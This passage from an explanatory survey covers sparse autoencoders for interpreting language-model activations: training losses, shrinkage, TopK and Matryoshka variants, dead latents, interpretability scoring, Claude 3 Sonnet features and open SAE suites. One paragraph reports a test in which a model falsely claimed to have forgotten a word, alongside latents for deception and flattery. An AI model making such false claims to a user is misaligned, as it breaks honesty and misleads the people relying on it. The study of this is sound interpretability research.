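If Cammarata is right, researchers could study MLP neurons directly instead of first training an SAE to separate their meanings. An SAE might even make the neurons harder to understand. Gao reports that the features Cammarata obtained from SAEs responded to a several times broader range of inputs than the original neurons did. Neurons also seem useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

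Interpreting the residual stream would still require another method, since it has no privileged basis. Neurons with one clear meaning each may even strengthen the case for superposition there. An MLP layer typically has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so if most of those neurons have distinct meanings and later layers use them separately, the stream has to carry more features than it has dimensions. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, similarly considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already but expects the residual stream to need a learned decomposition.

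## How sparse dictionary learning works

Sparse dictionary learning is the usual way to look for such a decomposition. It writes each activation vector x as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is a direction of length 1, and each f is the amount of that direction in x. For any one activation, most of the amounts are zero. The vector b is a constant that centres the data. The algorithm learns the dictionary of directions and the amounts together, from the activations alone.

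A single activation x provides little information, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can produce the same x in infinitely many ways. Requiring one dictionary to reconstruct millions of activations, each from only a few directions, provides the information needed. If the dictionary is already known, compressed sensing theory gives conditions under which the amount of each direction can be recovered exactly. With K active directions out of N, this takes roughly K log(N/K) dimensions, up to a constant factor. For 40 active directions out of 100,000, that is about 310, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of the smallest LLaMA-2 model. Learning the dictionary as well is harder, and there is no similarly simple guarantee for it.

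### From images to language models

In 1993 Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced the idea of writing each data point as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary that has more entries than the data has dimensions. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed learning the dictionary from the data. Their method, sparse coding, holds the dictionary fixed while it searches for the best sparse coefficients for each data point, then holds the coefficients fixed while it improves the dictionary, and repeats.

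In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) applied sparse coding to word vectors. They argued that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word, with more weight on the more common senses. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words. With 1,000 pairs, the GloVe vectors of the merged words had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted sums. They then learned about 2,000 directions and rebuilt each word vector from at most five of them. A direction for clothing, for example, can link one sense of "tie" to "shoe" and "jacket".

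In 2021 Zeyu Yun and others applied dictionary learning to BERT, an early transformer. A year later Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge used sparse autoencoders on a model similar to GPT-2. The method became popular after larger studies in 2023, including the one by Bricken and colleagues.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every activation, which is slow when there are billions of them. A sparse autoencoder instead uses a small network to compute all the amounts in one pass.

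1. The encoder gives each latent a score, w · (x − b) + e, where w is the latent's encoder vector and e its bias.
2. A ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The results are the amounts f₁, f₂, and so on.
3. The decoder adds up the dictionary directions in these amounts, which gives the reconstruction x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …
4. Training adjusts all the vectors and biases to minimise the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

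The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, discourages the use of many latents, and λ sets its strength. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number does not change smoothly, so gradient descent cannot use it.

The encoder has the same form as the last step of the toy model of superposition, ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The toy model learned to recover features its designers already knew, whereas an SAE learns from the activations alone.

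The directions must have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty just by rescaling. Making every f ten times smaller and every v ten times longer would leave the reconstruction unchanged and cut the penalty to a tenth. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead prevents this by multiplying each f in the penalty by the length of its v.

For *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran educational web text through three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream and, in the two smaller models, the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs. They then trained a separate SAE for each recorded location in each layer, in batches of 20,480 tokens. For the smallest model, the dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, of which 80 or 160 were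 active on a typical token.

Researchers then check the SAE on text it was not trained on. Explained variance measures how well it rebuilds the activations. Researchers also replace the activations with their reconstructions while the language model runs and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. These two measures don't always improve together. For the Qwen3 models, allowing more active latents hardly changed the explained variance but generally improved the predictions. Finally, people or another language model read the passages on which a latent is most active, propose a label, and test whether the label predicts when the latent is active on other text.

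### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strongly its latents should be active. Suppose an activation contains an amount a of one direction and nothing else, and the SAE reads this amount as c. Because the direction has length 1, the loss is

(a − c)² + λc.

Its derivative with respect to c is −2(a − c) + λ. Setting this to zero gives

c = a − λ/2.

With λ = 0.2, the SAE estimates a true amount of 1.0 as 0.9. More training doesn't correct this, because the loss is lower at c = 0.9 (0.19) than at the correct value (0.20). Weak features shrink by a larger proportion. An amount of 0.2 becomes 0.1, and anything below 0.1 becomes 0.

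In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out that the encoder both determines which latents are active and estimates how active they are. Only the first task needs a penalty, so their gated SAE computes two scores for each latent, one that switches it on or off and one that sets its strength, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first. In typical settings, it needed half as many active latents as a standard SAE for similar reconstruction quality, though each training step took up to 50% more computation.

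They also tested whether shrinkage was the whole problem by freezing the directions of a standard SAE and learning only a correction to the strengths. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the gated SAE's improvement, so most of the gain probably came from learning better directions.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) simplified the idea by using a JumpReLU, which sets every score below a threshold to zero and leaves higher scores unchanged. Suppose a latent's score is 1 when its feature is present and 0.2 when it is absent, because other features overlap with it. A ReLU would output the 0.2 unchanged. Lowering the bias by 0.2 would remove it but would also reduce the 1 to 0.8. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 outputs 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent.

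A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, and its penalty counts the active latents directly. Moving a threshold slightly usually has no effect on the loss for a single activation, so the ordinary gradient can't show which way to move it. The average loss over many activations does change, because a few scores always lie close to the threshold, and the training procedure estimates the gradient from those few. On Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than gated SAEs with the same number of active latents.

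### Choosing the number of active latents

With an L1 penalty, a researcher who wants an average of 50 active latents per token has to try different values of λ until the average is 50. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) brought this 2013 design to large language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It needs no penalty, so it also avoids shrinkage. To check this, Gao and colleagues recorded which latents were active, then readjusted only their strengths to get the best reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK ones.

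A drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly k latents, however much information its activation contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead. Suppose k is 2 and a batch contains two tokens, one with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the other with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps the two highest scores from each token. BatchTopK keeps the four highest overall, which are all three from the first token and one from the second.

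BatchTopK used a single latent for some tokens and more than 80 for others. It reconstructed activations better than TopK did in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Compared with JumpReLU, it reconstructed Gemma's activations better but usually degraded the model's predictions more. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so a token's latents don't depend on which other tokens are in the batch.

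### Nested dictionaries

None of these changes prevents a large dictionary from replacing general latents with narrow ones. A small SAE might have one latent for punctuation, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks and none for punctuation in general. A general latent can also fail to activate in some of the cases it should cover because a narrower latent activates instead, which is called absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found this in a toy BatchTopK SAE, so the L1 penalty is not the only cause.

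A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, addresses both problems by training several dictionaries inside one another. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tested a version with five nested dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The smallest dictionary contains the first 2,048 latents, the next contains the first 6,144, and the largest contains all 65,536. Each must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and the loss adds up the five reconstruction errors. The early latents have to be general because they must reconstruct the whole activation with few directions, while the later ones can specialise.

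With 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 in the Matryoshka SAE, compared with 0.49 in a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent to represent the first letter of a word, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, a small loss that is expected because splitting and absorption help the standard SAE reduce its error. Training also took about 50% longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents appear in every training run.

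### Scaling up

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes. The largest had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4. The reconstruction error fell as a power law in the amount of computation. They also fitted a formula for how the error depends on the number of latents and on k. In this formula, doubling the number of latents reduces one part of the error by about 11% when k is 32 and by about 14% when k is 128. A second part does not depend on the number of latents, and it equals about a fifth of the variance in the activations when k is 32. Gao and colleagues suggest that this part could be unstructured noise or a kind of structure that the SAE cannot capture.

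Larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error. Larger SAEs also did better on most other tests, such as whether a single latent could classify texts by language or sentiment. But the 16-million-latent SAE still lost a lot of the information GPT-4 uses. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The damage looks much smaller on a common measure that compares it with the effect of setting all the activations to zero. The same SAE scores 98.2% on that measure.

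### Dead latents

Many latents in a large SAE die, meaning that they stop activating on any input. If a latent's score is negative for all the training data, the ReLU always outputs zero and gradient descent has no signal to revive it. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million, which left about 12 million working latents in the largest SAE.

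An early remedy was to reinitialize dead latents periodically. Gao and colleagues instead initialized each encoder vector in the same direction as its decoder vector and added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. With both changes, 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without any remedy.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, try to prevent the problem instead. For a single latent to rebuild x = fv exactly, without biases, its score w · x must equal f, so w · v must equal 1. In ordinary SAEs, w · v is close to 1 for many latents but near zero for a large group that tends to be uninterpretable. Brzozowski and Chung build the condition into the encoder for every latent. In Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, this reduced dead latents to almost none, improved reconstruction, and made SAEs from different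 random starting points more alike. They did not test larger models.

### What a one-pass encoder misses

An SAE's encoder only approximates sparse coding. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that an encoder with one linear step and one simple nonlinearity cannot recover all sparse codes, even when the activations contain enough information to do so. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap.

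The toy model's three directions at 120° show why. The model halved the strengths of two features when both were active, and no other encoder of this kind would solve the problem. To read the first feature correctly in every combination of two features, an encoder would have to give the first direction a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0, which no linear readout of these directions can do. A search can recover the correct strengths because only one combination of at most two directions, in positive amounts, produces any given activation.

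One solution is to keep the SAE's dictionary and search for the amount of each dictionary entry separately for each activation. Another is to use a deeper encoder. O'Neill and colleagues found that an encoder with an extra layer gave more interpretable latents on GPT-2. *From superposition to sparse codes* leaves open which algorithms can do better than a simple encoder when there are tens of millions of latents.

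A more powerful encoder could also find patterns that the language model cannot use, because the model itself processes its activations with fairly simple layers. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues saw no evidence of this problem with their gated encoder, but they did not test whether the latents played a causal role in the model.

### What an optimal dictionary looks like

The dictionary that minimises the loss may not match the model's features, so even a perfect search could fail to find them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) leaves out the encoder and examines which dictionaries can minimise squared error plus the L1 penalty.

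One of the results is a condition that every pair of latents must meet. The second latent's activations are rescaled by subtracting their mean and then dividing by that mean, so that "off" becomes −1. The range of these rescaled values while the first latent is off must include −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two latents' directions. For example, if the second latent is independent of the first and is on 10% of the time, always at the same strength, the range runs from −1 to 9. Since −cos θ is always between −1 and 1, the pair meets the condition at any angle.

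Hierarchical concepts do not meet this condition. Suppose the first latent means "dog" and the second "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the range is the single value −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can never contain one latent for dogs and another that adds "labrador" to it.

If the directions for "dog" and "labrador" are at right angles and a labrador has strength 1 on both, using both latents gives a penalty of 2λ. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so a single latent pointing along it reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of only about 1.41λ. The SAE therefore lowers the penalty by using one latent for labradors and another for all other dogs. If the dictionary has room, the penalty also favours one latent for "red triangle" over separate latents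 for "red" and "triangle".

In a very wide dictionary, this continues until every ray of data from the central point b has its own latent. Dorrell concludes that splitting in larger SAEs is not evidence that a language model lacks hierarchies. The theory also explains why researchers had found pairs of latents with opposite directions in SAEs for Gemma 2. When a quantity is active more than half the time, the SAE's loss is lower if it represents the quantity with two latents, one for values above the median and one for values below it.

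Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations among 3,700 latents on text like the SAE's training data. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, so the condition could help detect, with little compute, when an SAE no longer fits its data. Passing the test doesn't show that the dictionary is optimal, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. The theory also covers only the L1 version of the loss.

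Other theoretical work is more favourable to SAEs but assumes more about the data. Dorrell cites a 2026 result by Jingyi Cui and others that SAEs recover the true features if the features are extremely sparse and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. Real concepts such as dogs and labradors are unlikely to meet those conditions.

### What the loss leaves out

The loss favours accurate reconstruction from few active latents or, in the L1 version, from latents whose activations have a small sum. It doesn't measure whether people can interpret the latents, so interpretable latents are a by-product. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with a separate direction for every possible activation, which would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active latent but reveal nothing about the model. The usual losses also ignore the order of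 the text. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), TopK and BatchTopK SAEs in effect treat the latents for different tokens as independent, although neighbouring words are usually about the same thing.

The loss also does not measure whether the model uses a direction. Suppose activations vary widely along a direction that later layers do not use, and only slightly along one that determines whether the model refuses a request. Representing the first direction reduces the squared error far more, so training will favour it when the SAE has few latents to spare. In 2024 Dan Braun and others proposed training SAEs to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. This accounts for what the later layers use, but it still does not directly reward latents that a person can understand.

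## Monosemantic features found in language models

A sparse autoencoder's loss doesn't reward interpretable latents, so researchers have to test after training whether a latent has one meaning. They look for three properties:

- Specificity: when the latent is active, the concept is usually present.
- Sensitivity: when the concept is present, the latent is usually active.
- A matching causal effect: changing the latent's activation changes the model's output in a way that fits the concept.

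A latent can be specific to a concept without being sensitive to it, and vice versa. A latent that is active only on mentions of the Eiffel Tower has perfect specificity for "monument" but low sensitivity. A latent that is active on every token has perfect sensitivity for every concept but can't distinguish between them. Low specificity is the more serious problem because a unit that responds to unrelated things is polysemantic. Low sensitivity may only mean that several latents share the concept or that the label is too broad.

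### One latent through every test

Bricken and colleagues applied all three tests to a few latents from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of the transformer's MLP activations. They looked most closely at an SAE with 4,096 latents, including the one for Arabic script.

"Towards Monosemanticity" labeled tokens automatically to test a latent for Arabic script, scoring each token by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. The latent was fairly specific, since 81% of the tokens on which it was active were in Arabic script. Over 40 million tokens, its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the score, which reflects both specificity and sensitivity. The latent was inactive on the prefix "al-" ("the"), where a second Arabic latent was active. When an Arabic character was split into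 two tokens, the latent was active only on the second.

To test the latent's causal effects, Bricken and colleagues first multiplied its direction by the model's output weights, which shows how the latent changes the score of each possible next token. The tokens it promoted most were Arabic characters and parts of them. Ablating the latent on Arabic text made Arabic tokens less likely and a full stop more likely. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the model continued with Arabic text, consistent with their interpretation. These effects are independent evidence for the label because the SAE was trained only on activations.

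A second transformer, trained on the same data from a different random initialization, had a very similar latent. The two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

The other latents show how much such results depend on the automatic labels. A latent for DNA sequences had a correlation of 0.8 with its label. In nearly all the sampled cases where the two disagreed, the text was DNA that the label had missed, for example because the letters had spaces between them. For base64, a way of writing data as text, the correlation was only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attribute this mostly to the label, which also covered hexadecimal strings, and those have their own latent. Both explanations are plausible, but a researcher who adjusts the concept after each disagreement will find it hard to refute any claim about what a latent represents.

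The tests show that an SAE can find latents that have one main meaning and that the model uses. They provide little evidence about the rest of the dictionary, because Bricken and colleagues chose concepts that a simple rule can recognise.

### The typical latent and the typical neuron

To find out how interpretable a typical latent is, co-author Adam Jermyn rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw examples from 11 equal ranges between zero and the unit's highest activation and rated each range separately, because a polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic when only its strongest examples are shown. The ratings reflected his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the examples and the unit's effects on the output.

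One rater judged the interpretability of 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons. The median rating was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons. A 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything rated above 8 quite interpretable. Stronger activations fitted the explanations better than weaker ones. The comparison left out 460 of the 4,096 latents because they were never or almost never active.

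The neurons in this small model were unusually hard to interpret. One responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Later results from Cammarata and from Tigges and colleagues suggest that neurons in large models would do much better in such a comparison.

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train models with monosemantic neurons by allowing only a few neurons to be active at once. This failed because a polysemantic neuron can give a lower cross-entropy loss than a monosemantic one, even in a model without superposition. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and has to predict which of four equally common tokens, A, B, C or D, comes next. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among the other three, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens,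 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The squared error used to train an SAE doesn't necessarily favor polysemanticity in this way.

The study does not establish how much of the model the interpretable latents explain. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real MLP activations, it preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. The largest SAE preserved 94.5%. Both figures include the contributions of latents that nobody can interpret.

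### Automated interpretability scores

A person can rate a few hundred latents but not millions. In 2023 Steven Bills and others at OpenAI automated the task for neurons, and other researchers soon applied their method to latents. The version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* has four steps:

1. Record the latent's activation on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
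2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and ask it to describe what the latent responds to.
3. Give only this description to GPT-3.5, and have it predict the latent's activation on each token of five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the latent's score.

A score of 1 means the description predicts the activations perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict them. In one dictionary, a latent for the letter W scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

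The score can overstate how interpretable a latent is, because strong activations dominate the correlation. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on five tokens of DNA, 3 on five tokens of unrelated computer code, and 0 on five other tokens. Given the description "DNA", the second model predicts 10 for the DNA tokens and 0 for the rest. The correlation is 0.96, although the description is wrong for half of the tokens on which the latent is active. If the fragments used for scoring left out the code, the score would rise to 1. This can happen because the code is not among the strongest examples and may be too rare to appear in a small random sample.

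The score is also a poor measure of sensitivity. Half of the fragments were chosen because the latent is strongly active on them, so few will contain the concept while the latent is inactive.

Using only random fragments would be fairer with a large sample, but most latents are never strongly active in a sample of 640 tokens, so the score tends to be too low. Bricken and colleagues compromised by drawing half of their examples from across the latent's whole range of activation. They also compared ranks instead of raw values, which would reduce the score in the DNA example to 0.87. Latents again scored higher than neurons. In a separate test, Claude used the description to judge whether a latent promotes a given next token. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

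A score can also be low because the model writing the description misses the pattern. Cunningham and colleagues note that models sometimes fail to find patterns that involve the next or previous token, and that their method doesn't show GPT-4 how a latent affects the output. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in these scores, so scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

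### Latents compared with other directions in Pythia

Latents can be compared with neurons and also with directions that other algorithms find without labels. Cunningham and colleagues compared several of these algorithms on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is as far as possible from a bell curve. The comparison also included random directions and the residual stream's own coordinates, with 150 directions from each method.

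On average, the latents scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. ICA scored about as well by layer 4, and in the last layer the latents scored barely higher than the alternatives. Scoring on random fragments alone lowered the scores for every method but left the latents ahead, especially in the early layers. The decline with depth could mean that SAEs work less well in later layers, or that latents there are easier to explain by their outputs, which the scoring doesn't measure.

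Cunningham and colleagues also tested causal effects in the larger Pythia-410M. The model completed sentences in which Alice gives a snack to Bob. They then replaced Bob with another name, ran the model again, and copied latent activations from the second run into the first, a few at a time, until the first run's predictions matched the second's. This required copying fewer latents than PCA components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage over PCA, so sparsity seems to be responsible.

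Individual latents also had sensible effects on the model's predictions. Ablating a latent for apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s". This latent was not active on every apostrophe, and separate latents covered words like "we'll" and "don't".

The study showed that latents could beat other unsupervised methods in models with several layers, but the dictionaries missed a lot of the information in the activations. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, making it as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. Results for MLP layers were mixed, because many latents there were never active.

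### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Both 2023 studies used small models, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people use. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested this on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs, the largest of which had 34 million latents, most of them dead. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

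One latent in the largest SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges and tourist attractions. To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activating passages from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clear match. It gave high ratings to passages with strong activations and lower ratings to those with weaker ones.

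*Scaling Monosemanticity* has no comparable measure of sensitivity, because it is hard to generate unbiased examples of an abstract concept. As a basic check, it tests the Golden Gate Bridge latent on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in other languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. That latent has the highest average activation in every language tested.

The latent also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. This is good evidence that it represents the bridge rather than particular words. Some latents were strongly active on many pictures regardless of what they showed, so Templeton and colleagues excluded latents that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift.

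Other latents represent more abstract concepts. One is active on many kinds of programming error, including division by zero and misspelled variables in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. Another is active on the names of functions that perform addition, including functions that only call another function to add two numbers.

In the steering tests, Templeton and colleagues held a latent at a multiple of its highest observed activation. With the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. With the latent for programming errors at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. With the same latent at minus five times its maximum, the model gave the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug. With the addition latent at five times its maximum, the model gave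 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

These effects match the labels, but steering used activations far above any that occur in normal use, so it doesn't show by itself what a latent does at its usual strength. Ablation is more informative. When the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the latents with the largest ablation effects were those for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The California latent was only the 97th most active on the prompt, so a list of the most active latents can miss those that matter most for the answer. Templeton and colleagues call this example somewhat cherry-picked, and similar analyses of some other prompts revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

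Some latents were related to deception, flattery and other behaviour relevant to safety. In one test, the model was asked to forget a word and falsely claimed that it had. Raising a latent for internal conflict to twice its maximum activation made the model reveal the word and say that it can't forget. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into such latents, since a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie.

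The latents were not copies of neurons. For 82% of a random sample from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. Randomly chosen latents also received higher automated interpretability scores than randomly chosen neurons.

The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept has its own latent depends mainly on how often it occurs. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. The largest SAE had about 12 million working latents, so this frequency was roughly once in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents for the same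 chance. A combination of latents may still represent a concept that lacks its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

Templeton and colleagues showed that SAEs find interpretable latents in a large commercial model, but they could not determine how good the dictionaries are. They had no correct dictionary to compare them with, so they used the training loss as an imperfect proxy. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more computation than training the model itself. They also suspected that some features are spread across several layers. A dictionary for the middle layer can't fully capture a feature that later layers help to compute.

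### Open dictionaries since Gemma Scope

Claude 3 Sonnet and its SAEs are private, so outside researchers depended on SAEs trained on open models. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, the first large open collection, with SAEs for every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and some layers of the largest. Llama Scope covers every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma Scope 2, released in 2025, covers Gemma 3, and Qwen-Scope, released in 2026, covers Qwen models.

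The SAE collection by He and colleagues covers three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. In the smallest, SAEs for the residual stream and the MLPs preserved the model's predictions better than those for the attention outputs. They did well in the first two layers, worse in the next few, and gradually better again in deeper layers. Steering with selected latents could also make the models refuse requests. The test counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a latent that only makes such phrases more likely could pass. Neither reconstruction nor this steering test measures how many of the latents have a single meaning, although the paper is titled *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

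Qian and Scherrer (2026) ran a more demanding causal test in *Language Defaults Before Content*, a study of how models choose the language of a translation. In Gemma 3 4B, they changed the activation at the last token of the prompt, at the layer where the switch to English takes place. When they copied in an activation from a prompt whose translation should be in English, or added a difference-of-means vector, 76–97% of the outputs were in English. They then tried to get the same effect with Gemma Scope 2 latents, which they had checked by hand to confirm that they matched the languages. They removed the active latents for the original language, added latents for English, or did both. The share of English outputs stayed at its normal 0–5%, even with up to 100 latents or four times the usual strength.

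The English direction seems to be spread over many latents, so this failure could occur even if every latent were labelled correctly. At the layers where the switch happens, the 50 most relevant latents could account for only about half of the variance in the direction, compared with 80% a few layers earlier. Poor reconstruction doesn't explain the failure, because the norm of the reconstruction error was only 4–10% of the activation's norm.

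For closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish, however, fifty latents captured more than 90% of the direction that separates them, but changing those latents did not switch the language. Copying the whole activation had little effect either, which suggests that activations at other token positions determine the language. A latent can therefore detect a language well without controlling it at the position where a researcher intervenes.

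The dictionaries also differed in quality. In the same experiments, the norm of the reconstruction error was 27–55% of the activation's norm with Qwen-Scope and 45–74% with Llama Scope. The error with Llama Scope was too large for Qian and Scherrer to run the steering test on Llama. They add that their results depend on the dictionaries and on how they selected the latents, so the failure in Gemma doesn't rule out a better sparse description.

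### Reading a latent's role from the weights

Descriptions based on activating text explain when a latent is active but not how it affects the rest of the computation. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, try to determine this effect from the model's weights alone. They multiply each latent's direction by the final matrix to find the ten tokens it promotes most. They call the latent semantic if these tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and if the latent's effect is concentrated on few tokens. For example, a latent that promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "chilled" meets these criteria.

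On average across layers, about a quarter of the latents passed in two Gemma 2 models. The share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and higher again near the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost zero in the early layers to more than half in the last. Many of Llama's early latents instead align with the embeddings of particular input tokens, which suggests they detect words rather than predict them.

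Ablation experiments supported the method. When Liu and Deng ablated a semantic latent, the score of its top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. When they ablated other latents that were active at the same position and had directions of the same length, the token's score changed by only 0.02 to 0.13.

Other latents direct attention in the next layer. Liu and Deng calculated how each latent would affect the queries and keys of that layer's attention heads. Some make a token attend to a few specific things, and others make it attract attention from later tokens. They ablated latents of both kinds and compared the change in the relevant attention with the change from ablating a comparable latent. Across the sets of latents tested, the median ratio ranged from 43 to 2,161 for the first kind and from 9 to 37 for the second. In a minority of pairs, the comparable latent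 had at least as large an effect. In both Gemma models, the number of attention-directing latents rises and falls every two layers, matching the model's alternation between local and full attention. Llama, which doesn't alternate, doesn't show this pattern.

Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of one layer, so half of that layer's latents pass each test by construction, and the figure of one quarter doesn't estimate how many latents are monosemantic. The requirement for similar spellings also counts against abstract concepts, since a latent for sarcasm or programming errors could have one meaning and still promote words with very different spellings. The stronger result is that a latent can have a precise, testable role in directing attention even if the tokens it promotes have nothing in common.

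## Whether the learned features are the model's own

Sparse autoencoders often produce latents that people can interpret and that together reconstruct most of an activation. These properties alone don't show that the model computes with those features, because a different dictionary might reconstruct the activations equally well, or the latents might look just as good in a model that had learned nothing. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

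### When activations determine the dictionary

Suppose a model's activations are sums of at most K directions from a fixed set. The set can be recovered only if each activation has a single such description. If two different combinations gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most 2K directions that sums to zero. This can't happen if every group of 2K directions is linearly independent, which is guaranteed when all cosine similarities between directions are below 1/(2K − 1) in absolute value. With similarities of up to 0.1, descriptions are therefore unique for up to five active features. This is a worst-case guarantee, and random directions usually allow many more active features.

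The data must also contain enough different combinations of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume a slightly stronger form of the independence condition and also assume that the activations cover every combination of K features at many different strengths. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer directions would need at least twice as many active features for some activations.

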